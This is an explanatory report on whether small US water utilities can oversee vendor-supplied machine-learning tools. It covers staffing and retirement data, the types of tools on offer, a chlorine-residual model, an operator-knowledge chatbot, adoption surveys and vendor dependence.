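# Small water utilities' capacity to oversee vendor-supplied machine-learning tools

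## What is a small water utility, and who runs it?

A water utility takes water from a well, river or reservoir, treats it until it is safe to drink, and pipes it to homes and businesses. Most water utilities in the United States are tiny, with a handful of employees who also read the meters and mend the pipes. Vendors (companies that supply software and usually host, update and support it) now sell utilities machine-learning tools, meaning software whose predictions or advice come from a model fitted to data. One tool might forecast tomorrow's demand, and another might recommend a chlorine dose or change the dose automatically. Someone at the utility has to be able to tell when such a tool is wrong, so it matters a good deal who that person is and what other work they have to do.

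Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, a community water system supplies the same population all year and has at least 15 connections or 25 residents. Nearly 49,500 of these systems supply more than 324 million people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Systems serving 3,300 people or fewer make up 81 percent of the total but supply only 7 percent of customers. Those serving fewer than 10,000 people make up 91 percent and supply about 17 percent of customers, according to Humphreys's *Small Water Systems* (2022), which also breaks the federal data down by owner.

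| People served | Systems | Share of all systems | Private owner | Local government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or fewer | 26,682 | 54% | 70% | 26% |
| 501 to 3,300 | 13,308 | 27% | 22% | 70% |
| 3,301 to 10,000 | 4,992 | 10% | 11% | 83% |
| More than 10,000 | 4,461 | 9% | 10% | 85% |

*US community water systems in 2022; percentages calculated from the counts in Humphreys. Tribes, states, the federal government and mixed owners hold the rest.*

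The smallest water systems are barely utilities in the usual sense. Humphreys notes that the private ones generally operate as a sideline of another business, such as a mobile home park, or as part of a homeowners association. Town councils and water boards are the typical owners only of systems that serve about 500 people or more.

Official definitions of "small" differ. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes the federal drinking water rules, sorts systems into five classes by the number of people they serve. A training presentation by the Environmental Finance Center Network lists them as very small (up to 500), small (501 to 3,300), medium (up to 10,000), large (up to 100,000) and very large. *Water and Wastewater Workforce* (2018), by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses only three classes, with "small" ending at 3,300 and "medium"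 at 100,000. The Safe Drinking Water Act uses thresholds of 500, 3,300 and 10,000 for different purposes. Below, a small utility is a system that serves 10,000 people or fewer, and a very small one serves 500 or fewer. This range is wide enough that a finding about a town of 9,000 may not hold for a trailer park with 90 residents.

Small systems also have less money, and they need more infrastructure per person. Pew Charitable Trusts' *States Find Innovative Ways to Support Rural and Small Water Systems* (2026) puts the infrastructure needed between 2021 and 2040 at $4,065 per person in systems serving fewer than 3,300 people, compared with $1,749 in systems serving more than 100,000. The gap exists partly because rural utilities need more miles of pipe for each customer.

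### The plant and its controls

Many small utilities pump groundwater from a well, add chlorine, and send the water to a storage tank and then the mains. River or reservoir water needs more treatment. The operator (the certified person responsible for running treatment or distribution) first adds a coagulant, usually an aluminium or iron salt, which makes fine particles stick together. Slow paddles help the clumps grow until they sink in a settling basin, and filters catch most of what remains. The operator then adds chlorine to kill microbes that got through. Some of that chlorine, called the residual, has to stay in the water to protect it on the way to the tap. Operators judge the water from day to day mostly by its residual and its turbidity, or cloudiness.

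Sensors can take both readings continuously, along with flow, pressure and tank level. The readings go to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches the pumps, valves and chemical feeders. The PLC compares each reading with a target value, called a setpoint. If the setpoint for the residual is 1.0 milligram per litre and the sensor reads 0.8, the PLC speeds up the chlorine pump until the reading returns to 1.0. Operators monitor and control the PLCs through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, often on a screen in the plant and sometimes on a phone at home. At a small utility, all this was probably programmed by an integrator, a contractor that installs control equipment. Some plants have much simpler equipment, such as a chlorine pump that runs at one speed until somebody turns a dial.

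The arithmetic behind a chlorine dose is simple. Kilograms of chlorine per day equal the dose in milligrams per litre multiplied by the flow in millions of litres per day. A plant that treats half a million litres a day at 2 milligrams per litre should use 1 kilogram a day. If it has used 2 kilograms, something is wrong with the pump, the flow meter or the number on the screen.

A machine-learning tool can be added to this equipment. In advisory mode, the tool recommends a setpoint and the operator decides whether to enter it. In closed-loop mode, the tool changes the setpoint itself. (Control engineers also call the PLC's ordinary feedback a closed loop, but below the term refers only to the tool changing setpoints.) In both modes the PLC still does the switching, but the source of the setpoint changes. An operator or integrator picked the old setpoint and can usually explain the choice,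 whereas a model computes the new one from patterns in past data, and the operator may have no explanation for it. Manual operation means running the plant by hand, with neither the tool nor the automatic controls.

### The working week

The National Research Council's *Safe Water From Every Tap* (1997) describes an operator named Joe's working day on 12 December 1995. Joe was also a township supervisor and employee, so he started the day at 4 a.m. ploughing snow. He got to the treatment plant at 9 a.m., where he checked the chlorine monitor, the turbidity of the source water and the flow meter, and recorded the readings. He also inspected the chlorinator and its solution tank, ran calibration checks on chlorine and turbidity, and finished with a round of the distribution system that took less than half an hour.

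Those are the daily tasks. Others come round by the week, month or year, and the list in the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's *Water System Operator Roles and Responsibilities* is long. The operator of a small system collects samples (or oversees whoever does), files reports with the state, flushes the mains through hydrants, exercises valves so that they do not seize, services the pumps, updates the maps, answers complaints, inspects locks and fences, explains to the board why the system needs money, and attends the courses that keep the licence valid. Then there are the nights. In a survey of utilities of which AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026) gives the results, 56 percent reported that on-call work generally required overtime and 54 percent reported the same of emergency repairs. (AWWA is the American Water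 Works Association, the sector's main professional body.)

Workloads like Joe's still exist, and *Testimony of Eric Hill* (2026) describes one on a larger scale. Hill manages the water and sewer board of Russellville, Alabama, and spoke to a House subcommittee in February 2026 for the associations that represent rural utilities. He said that 26 employees run both a drinking water plant and a wastewater plant, with the pipes, pumps, billing and customer service for each. The board has no engineering department, compliance officer or lawyer. The employees who read meters in the morning also respond when a main breaks at 2 a.m.

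By contrast, Charlotte Water, in North Carolina, has 1,000 employees at 17 locations, three water treatment plants and more than a million customers, according to EPA's *America's Water Sector Workforce Initiative* (2020). A utility of that size can employ engineers, laboratory chemists and IT specialists. GAO found that large utilities may have dozens of operators working alongside electricians, instrument technicians and machinists, while a rural utility may have a single operator who also has other duties. According to the National Research Council, as a system grows, each employee covers fewer areas and knows each one better. A small utility therefore has only generalists to check a machine-learning model, which is a specialist's task.

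Utilities as thinly staffed as Joe's appear to be common. The American Public Works Association's *US Water Workforce* reports that more than half of all water and wastewater utilities have one or two employees, and about 85 percent have three or fewer. It is unclear where these figures come from, but a rough calculation makes them plausible. The country has about 131,000 water and wastewater operators, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators*. Spread over 49,500 community water systems and some 16,000 wastewater utilities, that is an average of about two operators each. Since big utilities have dozens, many small ones must have only one, or share one with their neighbours. Russellville, with 26 people, is well staffed by comparison.

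### Age, pay and vacancies

Most operators start with a high school diploma and learn on the job, typically passing the state licensing exams along the way. Federal rules set minimum standards for certifying drinking water operators, and each state runs its own programme. Higher licence levels allow more complicated work without supervision. Licences often do not carry over between states, which makes it harder for utilities to recruit from out of state. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the median wage for operators was $60,020 in May 2025, compared with $50,980 for all workers. However, Hill told Congress that small and rural systems cannot match what larger utilities and private firms offer.

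The evidence on vacancies is thin. In 2017 GAO interviewed six large and five small utilities, which it noted do not represent the country. The large ones each had between 2 and 60 unfilled operator posts, or roughly 2 to 15 percent of their operators. Only one small utility had a vacancy, a single post out of 44, but a utility of that size is very different from the one-person systems that make up so much of the sector. The small utilities also told GAO that they had trouble finding certified operators and hired beginners to train instead. None of them had done any workforce planning, while five of the six large ones had.

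Operators are somewhat older than other workers. Their median age was 46.4 in 2016, when the national median was 42.2. EPA's *Interagency Water Workforce Working Group Report to Congress* (2024) gives a more recent median of 48 for the water workforce. Hill claims that the average operator is approaching 60 in many states, which is well above these national figures. An industry press release in Water Online, *EPA Report Warns Of Critical 'Labor Shortage And Longterm Staffing Risks'* (2026), gives an average of 50 in New England and calls the region the most vulnerable in the country.

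### Is a third of the workforce about to retire?

People discussing the water workforce often warn that a third or even half of it will soon retire. Such figures go back at least to 2008, when a task force of the Water Environment Federation, a professional body for wastewater, projected that 37 percent of water utility workers and 31 percent of wastewater workers would retire within ten years. An old EPA web page, *Water Sector Workforce*, repeated the projection. AWWA also surveyed utilities in 2008. Among those that replied, nearly a third of executives and a quarter of operators would be eligible to retire by 2013. Two years later, a report that AWWA co-sponsored cited this survey for the broader claim that 30 to 50 percent of all utility workers would be eligible within ten years. In a footnote, GAO traced the claim to a small, self-selected sample of utilities and judged that the percentages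 could not be generalised.

In 2020 EPA still warned that 30 to 50 percent of water workers would be eligible to retire within five to ten years, and wrote that GAO and the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had come to similar conclusions in 2018. This misdescribes GAO's main finding, which was that the need to replace operators was roughly similar to the need in other occupations. The Brookings report, *Renewing the Water Workforce* (Kane and Tomer, 2018), did describe a "silver tide" of retirements, but its 50 percent figure referred to staff vacancies "in some cases". When an EPA official used the 30 to 50 percent figure again in 2024, Michigan Public's *Retirements by water and wastewater plant operators are leading to workforce shortages* (2024) traced it to Brookings and noted that the data are hard to confirm.

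The wording has become stronger as the claim has been repeated. "Eligible to retire" became "expected to leave the industry" through retirement, attrition or career change in Hill's testimony, and "expected to retire by 2035" in the press release that Water Online carried. The end of the ten-year window also keeps moving, from 2018 in an earlier version to 2035 now.

EPA told Congress in 2024 that roughly one-third of operators were 55 or older in 2021, citing later work from Brookings. This claim is better founded because surveys can measure age, although not very well for so small an occupation. The 2016 estimate was 24.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 38.7), compared with 22.7 percent for all workers. If the 2021 figure comes from the same household survey, which seems likely, the apparent jump from a quarter to a third could be mostly noise. EPA still uses the figure,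 which appears in WaterWorld's *EPA roundtable aims to strengthen water workforce as retirements loom* as a third of the workforce "nearing retirement age".

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects operator jobs to fall by 6 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 131,000 to 123,500, partly because automation reduces the need for staff. It also expects about 10,000 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. In the last decade's projections, which GAO tabulated, 2.8 percent of operators would leave the labour force each year, through retirement or for other reasons, and 5.3 percent would move to another occupation. The rates for all workers were 4.7 and 6.2 percent.

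A rate of 2.8 percent a year adds up to 28 percent over ten years, so "about a third" is plausible. But in any trade where careers last about thirty years and ages are evenly spread, about a third of workers are always within ten years of retirement, so the figure does not indicate an unusual wave of retirements. Water operators leave at a lower rate than most workers, and those who do leave are more likely to take other jobs than to retire.

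This is little comfort to a utility with one operator. National rates average over Charlotte and Joe's township, but when Joe leaves, his system loses its whole operating staff in a day. Hill described the knowledge lost with such a person, including which valves to turn first, which pumps run hot, and which lines are likely to freeze. Little of that is in any database a vendor could use to fit a model.

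### Capacity to run a system, and capacity to oversee a tool

Under American regulation, a water system has "capacity" if it can run itself and keep complying with the law. EPA divides capacity into technical, managerial and financial kinds. Technical capacity covers an adequate water source, adequate infrastructure, and staff who know how to use it. Managerial capacity covers accountable owners, enough staff in a workable organisation, and good links to outside help. Financial capacity covers sufficient revenue, creditworthiness and sound control of the accounts. Software is not listed among these elements, though one could stretch "technical knowledge" or "external linkages" to include it.

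The capacity to oversee a tool is narrower and has four parts. One such tool might recommend a chlorine dose at a plant with one operator.

1. The operator understands the tool's purpose: what it predicts, which sensors it relies on, and in what conditions nobody should trust it. A vendor's training session may cover the first two. The third is harder, because it depends on the local river as much as on the software.
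2. The operator can check the output against something that does not depend on the tool, such as a handheld chlorine test or the envelope arithmetic above. Time counts here as much as skill. A check that takes twenty minutes will not happen on a morning that began with a snowplough.
3. The operator can overrule the tool. This takes a control that works, so that a value entered by hand stays entered, and it takes the authority and confidence to use it. Written rules would help with the authority, but 49 percent of respondents to the survey that AWWA published in April 2026 had no policy governing the use of AI.
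4. The utility can run without the tool, for an hour during an outage or for good if the vendor goes out of business.

A utility can have some of these and lack others. A veteran operator who knows nothing about how a model works may still spot at a glance a bad dose that a newcomer with a better grasp of software may miss. The utility's own staff also don't need to have all of the knowledge. The National Research Council warned in 1997 that "knowing how to turn handles and record meter readings is not enough" to deal with a malfunction, but it accepted that a small system could get the missing expertise from a consultant, a larger utility or the state if the help came on short notice.

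The fourth part is the easiest to lose without noticing. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, every operator must be able to run the plant's equipment manually when power or electrical trouble stops it. Operators who spent years choosing doses themselves can do so again, but a trainee who arrives after the tool is in place and the previous operator has retired may never have chosen one.

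## Which machine-learning tools are small utilities offered, and how many use them?

Vendors may offer small utilities anything from software that drafts letters to software that sets the chlorine dose. For oversight, the main difference between these tools is how directly their output affects the water. A bad chlorine dose can make people ill, which is more serious than an embarrassing letter. The table below sorts the tools on that basis. Most of the types appear in a blog post for small systems by Pham, a consultant at the Government Finance Officers Association.

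| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and reporting assistant | Logs, invoices, regulations, typed questions | Text, spreadsheets, draft reports | Clerk or operator | Wasted time, or a wrong figure in a report to the state |
| Leak and pipe-failure prediction | Flow, pressure and meter readings; pipe age and material; past breaks | An alarm, or a ranked list of pipes | Repair crew, or the board when it budgets for new pipe | A hole dug for nothing, or a leak that keeps running |
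| Demand forecast and pump schedule | Past use, weather, tank levels, electricity prices | Tomorrow's demand and the best hours to pump | Operator | A bigger power bill; at worst an empty tank and lost pressure |
| Chemical-dose advice | Turbidity, temperature, pH, flow | A recommended dose or a predicted residual | Operator | Under-treated water, or too much chlorine in it |
| Closed-loop control | The same readings, continuously | A new setpoint | PLC | The same, possibly before anyone has looked |

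Office assistants mostly run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They are the easiest tools for a small utility to get because they need no sensors. Bonawandt (2025), in *How AI Can Solve The "Silver Tsunami" And Support Small Water Utilities*, puts the price of Microsoft's Copilot at $30 a month per person. Such software can also read handwriting, which is useful where plant logs are still kept on paper. The town of Victoria, Virginia, turns its handwritten water quality logs into spreadsheets this way, according to Qatium's *How GenAI is Supercharging Digital Transformation for Rural Water Utilities* (2025). But if the software misreads a disinfectant residual of 0.1 as 0.7, the spreadsheet will hide a day when the water had almost no protection, and nobody will find the error without checking the handwritten log.

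For leak detection, the vendor fits a model to the normal flow and pressure at each hour, and the software raises an alarm when readings differ from them. Pipe-failure prediction instead uses records to rank pipes by how likely they are to break. In the research reviewed in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (Rapp et al., 2023), leaks and pipe condition appeared to be the most common subject. They are also fairly safe uses to start with, since a crew that digs in the wrong spot loses only a morning. But a small town has few recorded breaks to train a model on. With only a dozen, the model will probably reflect other towns' pipes more than the town's own.

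A demand forecast lets the operator fill the tank while electricity is cheap. Its mistakes are easy to see because the screen shows the tank level falling faster than it should. Dosing mistakes are harder to spot because they show up in the chlorine residual some time after the water has passed the chlorine pump, and only if the residual sensor is accurate.

Dose advice and closed-loop control also need the most equipment. Pham writes that many small utilities lack the sensors, SCADA or digital meters to produce the data these tools need. Rapp and colleagues cite a figure that 93 percent of North American utilities have SCADA, which is hard to reconcile with Pham's account unless the sample leaned towards larger utilities. If Pham is right, many small utilities would have to buy a lot of hardware before they could install the most dangerous tools on the list.

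A product's place in the table depends on how people use it. An operator with a Copilot subscription for writing reports can also type in today's turbidity and ask how much chlorine to add. The utility then gets dosing advice even though it never bought a dosing tool and no vendor fitted a model to its water.

### Predicting the chlorine residual

An early machine-learning tool meant for small plants came from Georgia in 2023. Operators have to choose a chlorine dose before knowing how much will remain as residual, because chlorine reacts with substances in the water and the amount left varies with temperature and source. *Inexpensive monitoring process powered by machine learning could aid in water treatment*, from the US National Science Foundation, which helped fund the research, says that operators must often estimate. It presents the tool as a help to small, rural plants, which typically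 rely on chlorine alone for disinfection.

Helm, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Development of gradient boosting-assisted machine learning data-driven model for free chlorine*, applied gradient boosting to a year of records from one treatment plant. The records covered water quality, such as temperature, turbidity and pH, and operations, such as flow rates. Gradient boosting builds a series of small decision trees. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests, such as whether the water is colder than 12 degrees, and adds a small correction to the prediction so far. The software fits each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones, and the sum of the corrections is the predicted chlorine residual.

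The team built four versions, and the best reached an R² of 0.937. R² is the share of the variance in the readings that a model explains, so this one left 6.3 percent unexplained. The square root of 0.063 is about 0.25, so the typical error is about a quarter of the residual's standard deviation. At a plant where that standard deviation was 0.2 milligrams per litre, the model would typically miss by about 0.05, which is close enough to be useful on an ordinary day.

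The result may not carry over to a small plant. The Georgia plant can treat 98 million gallons (about 370 million litres) a day, some 740 times the flow of the half-million-litre plant in the earlier chlorine example. A plant that size has instruments and records that a one-operator system may lack. The data also cover only one year, so they include each season once and may not include a serious drought or flood. NSF notes that the researchers want more data to widen the range of conditions in which the model applies.

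Helm and colleagues report that some operating parameters "vastly improved" the predictions even though, in theory, they have no causal effect on the residual. NSF describes the final version as limited to intuitive, physical relationships, and it is not clear how the two accounts fit together. Using such correlations to forecast is harmless as long as the plant keeps running as it did before, but can cause harm when someone uses the forecast to choose a dose.

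Suppose the operator always raises the dose when the river turns muddy, and the mud uses up more than the extra chlorine. The plant's records will then show low residuals when doses are high. A model fitted to those records could predict tomorrow's residual very well, but if someone used it to compare doses, it could indicate that adding chlorine lowers the residual. It is not known whether the Georgia model has this fault, because the published result only measures how well it predicts. A vendor who wanted to use the model to recommend doses would have to test it again for that purpose, at the plant that was going to use it.

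NSF also lists among the findings that such models can be "analogous to operator experience". The comparison is partly right, since experienced operators also rely on signs they cannot fully explain. But they can look at the river and notice new conditions, whereas the model receives only the readings its designers chose.

### A chatbot built from one operator's experience

Another Georgia project began with an operator's experience instead of a plant's records. Jerry Kemp, who was 82 when Bonawandt wrote about him, had been an operator for more than four decades. Utilities across rural Georgia used to ask him for advice, even after he retired. The Water Research Foundation, which funds studies for its subscribing utilities, recorded hours of interviews with him and combined them with regulations, water quality data and other technical material to build a chatbot called "What Would Jerry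 Do?: Chlorine". It answers operators' questions in detail and adds a "pro tip from Jerry". Qatium places the pilot in Carlton, Georgia, and describes chlorine as the first subject, which suggests that others may follow.

Bonawandt writes that the Foundation "trained the AI" on the interviews. In a small pilot, this probably means that an existing language model searches the transcripts, not that anyone built a new model. Bonawandt also says that the tips are in Kemp's own words. If the software copies them from the transcripts, an operator could in principle trace each tip to its source interview, but if the model composes them, it could produce advice in Kemp's voice that Kemp never gave.

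A new operator working alone, with no predecessor to call, can get from the chatbot some of the help Kemp used to give over the phone. The chatbot is also cheap to share because it needs no sensors or data from the town that uses it, but this means it has no local knowledge. An operator in another county may learn from Kemp's interviews what to do when a residual drops overnight, but not which of the town's mains is a dead end where chlorine fades. Neither Bonawandt nor Qatium mentions any link to a plant's instruments, so the chatbot's answers presumably depend on what the operator types, including any wrong readings.

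Neither of them reports a test of whether the answers are correct. Language models sometimes give wrong answers confidently, and a wrong answer about chlorine is more serious than one about an invoice. An inexpensive test would be to put the same fifty questions to Kemp and the chatbot, and have another licensed operator mark the answers without knowing which were which.

### How many utilities use them?

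No good count exists of the small utilities that use machine-learning tools. The most carefully designed survey, by Rapp and colleagues, deliberately excluded them because large utilities seemed the most likely to have tried AI and because contacting a decent fraction of the small ones would have been impractical. Rapp and colleagues used a federal database to identify 493 utilities serving 100,000 people or more, invited 366 of them, and got 49 valid responses.

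Twelve of the 49 large utilities that responded, or 24 percent, had used some form of AI. None had a full-scale tool in continuous use. Some were experimenting with predictions, some were running models by hand, and some had connected a model to part of the system. Only a few had used AI in treatment, and more had used it in the pipe network. With so few responses, the margin of error is as much as 13 percentage points either way, even if the utilities that did not reply resemble those that did. They may not, since some of the people contacted wrote back that they did not know how to answer. Rapp and colleagues finished the work before ChatGPT came out, so the 24 percent is out of date. It still suggests that very few small utilities were using AI at the time, since three-quarters of the large ones had not knowingly tried it.

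Researchers at Virginia Tech approached small utilities for a planning framework called aiWATERS, which Pham lists among the guidance available to small systems. Only 11 utilities answered, most of them large, and the researchers counted any utility serving under 50,000 people as small, which is five times the limit used here. The small ones used no AI. They intended to explore it over the next five to ten years and relied on consultants and vendors for the expertise. There are too few answers to estimate a rate of use, but they fit with what else is known about staffing at small utilities.

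AWWA's *State of the Water Industry* is the largest recent survey, with 2,171 responses collected between 21 September and 31 October 2025. AWWA reports that 56 percent expected at least some positive impact from generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images or code, but this figure does not show how many use them. The 49 percent with no AI policy, mentioned earlier, come from the same survey. Smart Cities Dive, a news site, reported that figure as "nearly half of water utilities", but the survey counted individual professionals, several of whom may work for the same utility.

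Few of those professionals seem to have come from small systems. According to Water Finance & Management's *Familiar issues top AWWA's State of the Water Industry report*, about two-thirds of respondents were from utilities and had at least 11 years' experience, at systems with more than 10,001 connections. Taken literally, this means that consultants, suppliers, newer staff and everyone from smaller utilities together made up at most about a third of respondents. The cut-off is also high. A connection typically serves a household or a business, so 10,001 connections serve roughly 25,000 people, and a utility below the cut-off could still be too large to count as small in the sense used here.

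The survey was voluntary, and AWWA mostly reaches larger utilities. Mitchell Williams, a law firm that summarised the report, says AWWA has more than 4,300 member utilities, which supply roughly 80 percent of North America's drinking water. Even if all of these were American community water systems, they would make up less than a tenth of the country's 49,500. The full report breaks respondents down by number of connections and includes at least one result for small systems, on cybersecurity. AWWA could therefore probably report what its small-utility respondents think about AI, though not how many small utilities use it.

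WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (August 2026), a survey of 100 professionals, describes AI adoption as "almost nonexistent", which is consistent with the older figures. The survey covers asset management, which means planning the repair and replacement of pipes and equipment, so it provides little evidence about chatbots or dosing.

All of these surveys could miss some use. Rapp and colleagues point out that AI may already be embedded in processes whose operators do not think of it as AI. For example, a metering package that flags unusual consumption may contain a model that utility staff do not know about. An operator who asks a free chatbot about a pump fault may not mention it to a manager or in a survey. Actual use at small utilities is therefore probably higher than managers would report, at least for office tools. There is no comparable reason to suspect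 unreported closed-loop control by models at small plants.

### Where the evidence of benefit comes from

Most of the evidence that the tools help comes from people who sell them or have a project to promote. Rapp and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers or AI vendors had produced most of the reported work. Their own survey of users found modest benefits. Of the 12 large utilities that had used AI, three reported that it helped automate a complex system, two that it saved money and one that it improved water quality. One utility had adopted AI to save money, time and labour but got other benefits instead.

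The evidence for small utilities is thinner. The examples from Carlton and Victoria come from Qatium, a vendor of digital water-management software that is taking part in the research project behind them, and from Bonawandt's column, which ends by promoting an online event with one of the project's leaders. Neither source reports a measured result, such as hours saved or violations avoided. Pham has no obvious product to sell and is frank about the obstacles, but the post's claims of benefit are weakly sourced. Its footnote for a statement attributed to EPA about digital tools links to a list of past webinars, and the link carries ChatGPT's referral tag. Helm and colleagues, who are university researchers, measured only the accuracy of a prediction, at a very large plant. None of these sources reports an independent measurement of benefit at a small utility.

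The Water Research Foundation has had two relevant projects. The one on generative AI, project 5321, has a budget of $68,500, according to the Foundation's *The Role of Generative AI (GenAI) for the Global Water Sector*, and tests existing language models on everyday tasks. AWWA runs it with the Water Environment Federation and a consultancy, Karmous Edwards Consulting. Qatium reports that more than 20 American utilities have taken part, along with others from Britain and South Korea, and that they write up each experiment and share what they learn every month. The only two utilities that presented at the Foundation's webcast on the interim results, DC Water and Hampton Roads Sanitation District, are both large. Bonawandt reports that DC Water gave its employees 12 weeks of training on AI tools, but a town with one operator could hardly do the same.

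Project 5189 is a framework for adopting AI. Slides in an EPA workforce presentation (2024) describe a plan to survey and interview both utilities and vendors, quantify the benefits, and "increase its adoption where it is appropriate". A vice president of Arcadis, an engineering consultancy, presented the project's interim results in a webcast. The Foundation already called AI in the water sector "a strategic imperative" in its announcement of that webcast, *Quantifying the Impact of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-Based Approaches to Utility Performance*. A consultancy may well know more about such tools than anyone else available, but it also stands to gain if utilities decide they need them.

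In March 2026 the Foundation listed both reports as forthcoming. By November, Water Canada's *It's a People Project* (2026) called the generative AI study and an AI adoption framework, apparently the one the Foundation had listed, "landmark 2026 publications" that reach the same conclusion. Judging by its title and its own advice, the article took that conclusion to be that the workforce should come first. Practical guidance on safety took longer. At the end of September, Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, written by a group that included one of the generative AI project's leaders, said the group's guide to the safe use of AI was still to come.

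The Water Research Foundation's most direct statement about small utilities is in its 2026 call for a follow-up study, *Evaluating Scalability, Reproducibility, and Impact of GenAI and Agentic AI*. ("Agentic" AI carries out multi-step tasks with little human input.) The call says that information is limited on whether a tool that works at one utility will work at another, and that small and medium utilities "not currently piloting" such tools stand to gain particularly from the research. This wording allows that some are piloting them, and Qatium says that systems with only a few hundred residents are already testing generative AI. Most likely, a few small utilities have joined pilots and the great majority have not.

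The follow-up study is to take at least four generative AI applications that have worked at one utility and repeat each at two more, for a total of at least eight trials. The utilities must be of different sizes, a person must stay in the loop, and one of the applications must deal with training and passing on knowledge, as the Jerry chatbot does. The researchers will also repeat one simple agentic application, review the literature and catalogue agentic tools. They have $200,000 of Foundation money and 15 months for all of this. Proposals were due on 20 May 2026, so a study that takes the full 15 months could not finish before late August 2027.

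Repeating pilots elsewhere is the right idea, and this is the first plan in the sector that could show whether these tools work outside the utilities that built them. For each trial, the call requires researchers to document the data and expertise the tool needs, the security safeguards, the lessons learned, and early effects such as staff time saved. It does not require them to record how often the tool was wrong.

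## What does a utility depend on its vendor for?

When a utility uses a hosted tool, the sensors are in its plant, but the data and the model are on someone else's computers, and the utility pays for access. By contrast, a utility that buys a pump owns it, and any competent mechanic can repair it. How much this difference matters depends on which parts of the tool the utility can see, change, or take with it when it leaves the vendor.

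### From the sensor to the recommendation

Hach, which makes water-testing instruments, runs a hosted service called Claros. Claros collects readings from a plant's instruments and displays them on a web page, along with maintenance reminders. Customers can also order remote support for Hach's real-time controllers, which adjust treatment as the readings change.

One of Hach's products recommends or sets the coagulant dose. Hach's *Optimal Coagulant Dosage Control Of Raw Water* describes a "feedforward" model, which uses machine learning to work out the dose from measurements of the raw water. Feedback from later readings can then correct the dose. Hach, the vendor, reports that plants used about 10 percent less coagulant to reach similar turbidity after settling.

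The table shows the path of a coagulant dose through the system. It is based on the assumption that this product falls under the published Claros terms, which seems likely because they cover Hach's "Process Management" products.

| Step | Who controls it | What the utility can see or change | What it keeps if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Utility | Choice, installation, calibration and upkeep | The sensors |
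| Data storage | Hach, on Microsoft's servers | Its own readings, but not the database | Any copies it has made |
| Model | Hach | The output | Past recommendations, if it saved them |
| Updates and retraining | Hach | Release notes | Any notes it saved |
| Alarm thresholds | Partly the utility | Sensor settings; the terms do not cover the rest | Settings it has written down |
| Link to the PLC | Both | Hach needs a signed form to change controller settings | The PLC |
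| Support | Hach | It can ask for help | Whatever its staff have learned |

*Sources: Hach's terms for Claros and its July 2020 security paper.*

The utility has "sole responsibility" for the accuracy of its data, so if a dirty turbidity probe leads to a bad dose, Hach can blame the probe. This is reasonable, since only somebody at the plant can clean the probe, but it leaves a busy operator responsible for the part that needs the most upkeep.

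Customers can access their readings through a web page or a programming interface, according to Hach's security paper. Hach tells customers in its terms to make regular backups, and no clause requires it to return the data when the service ends. A utility that never made copies could lose years of readings, which another vendor would need in order to fit a replacement model.

Hach owns the algorithms, treats them as a trade secret, and owns any custom modifications. If Hach adapted a model to a town's river, the town would have no right to the result. Hach's terms also forbid customers from letting a third party use the service, which might discourage a utility from giving an outside engineer a login to check it.

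In its security paper, Hach promises release notes before any change to the system, but it is unclear whether this includes refitting a model to new data. If the recommended coagulant dose rises overnight from 30 to 34 milligrams per litre while the river looks the same, an operator who doesn't know that the vendor refitted the model the day before may spend the morning looking for a change in the water instead of suspecting the model.

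Hach's staff may recommend new controller settings after a remote session, but they need a signed form from the customer before they apply them. The form is a useful safeguard, though it covers only the settings and not each dose the controller then calculates. Hach's staff connect through TeamViewer, a remote-access program, and the next section covers the risks of such connections.

Hach does not guarantee that its service will be available, and may suspend or end the service for "any reasonable purpose", with notice when practicable. Its liability is limited to $100,000 or one year's fees, whichever is lower. A utility that pays $5,000 a year could recover no more than $5,000 for most losses. The limit does not apply to wilful misconduct or to harm to life or health.

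Other tools need no connection to the plant. *Barriers to Technology Adoption in the Water Treatment Industry*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Akron (Adams, 2022), describes one used in Campbell, Ohio. Operators enter water quality readings into Fontus Blue's cloud software and use it to simulate different treatments. The vendor's staff calibrated the models and trained the operators, and they still train new operators. Campbell later recorded its lowest ever level of trihalomethanes, harmful by-products of chlorination.

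That result comes from Fontus Blue's own case study. The thesis adviser, Christopher Miller, also appears to be the company's founder, since AIM2Flourish's *Fontus Blue* describes the founder as a professor at the same university. But the account shows that a utility can depend heavily on a vendor even when the software cannot operate any valves. If Fontus Blue closed, Campbell would lose the people who calibrate its models and teach its new operators.

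### Why leaving is difficult

Lock-in means that leaving a vendor costs so much that a utility stays even when it would prefer another product or none. Data are the most familiar cause. A contract for utility billing software from Harris (2024) defines "Data Export Fees" as what the customer pays to take its data out. Fracta sells a machine-learning tool for managing water mains. Its contract with Everett, Washington, distinguishes the city's data from "Normalized Customer Data", the version Fracta has cleaned to work in its system. A utility that leaves with only its original files may have to pay somebody to clean them again.

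The program inside the PLC can be an even bigger problem. In July 2026, after attackers had locked operators out of their controllers, WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, advised utilities in *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) to keep their own secure backup of the PLC code so that the integrator does not hold the only copy. Otherwise, a utility with a failed PLC has to wait for that integrator or use another contractor, who may have to rewrite the program from scratch.

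Even large cities can have only one possible supplier. Savannah, Georgia, renewed a SCADA maintenance contract for $45,760.75 without competition because only one company could provide the support, according to the City of Savannah's *Motion to Authorize the City Manager to Execute a Contract* (2019).

Subscriptions also make a utility depend on its vendor for continued access. According to AIM2Flourish, Fontus Blue's product began as an Excel spreadsheet that Miller sold to treatment plants, and later became a desktop-style application and then a cloud service. A plant can keep using a spreadsheet for years without paying anyone, but it loses a cloud service when it stops paying. BlueConduit, which predicts where lead pipes are, charges an annual subscription and a one-time implementation fee. A town that wanted to skip a year to save money would need to ask whether it could keep the predictions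 and whether it would have to pay the implementation fee again when it came back.

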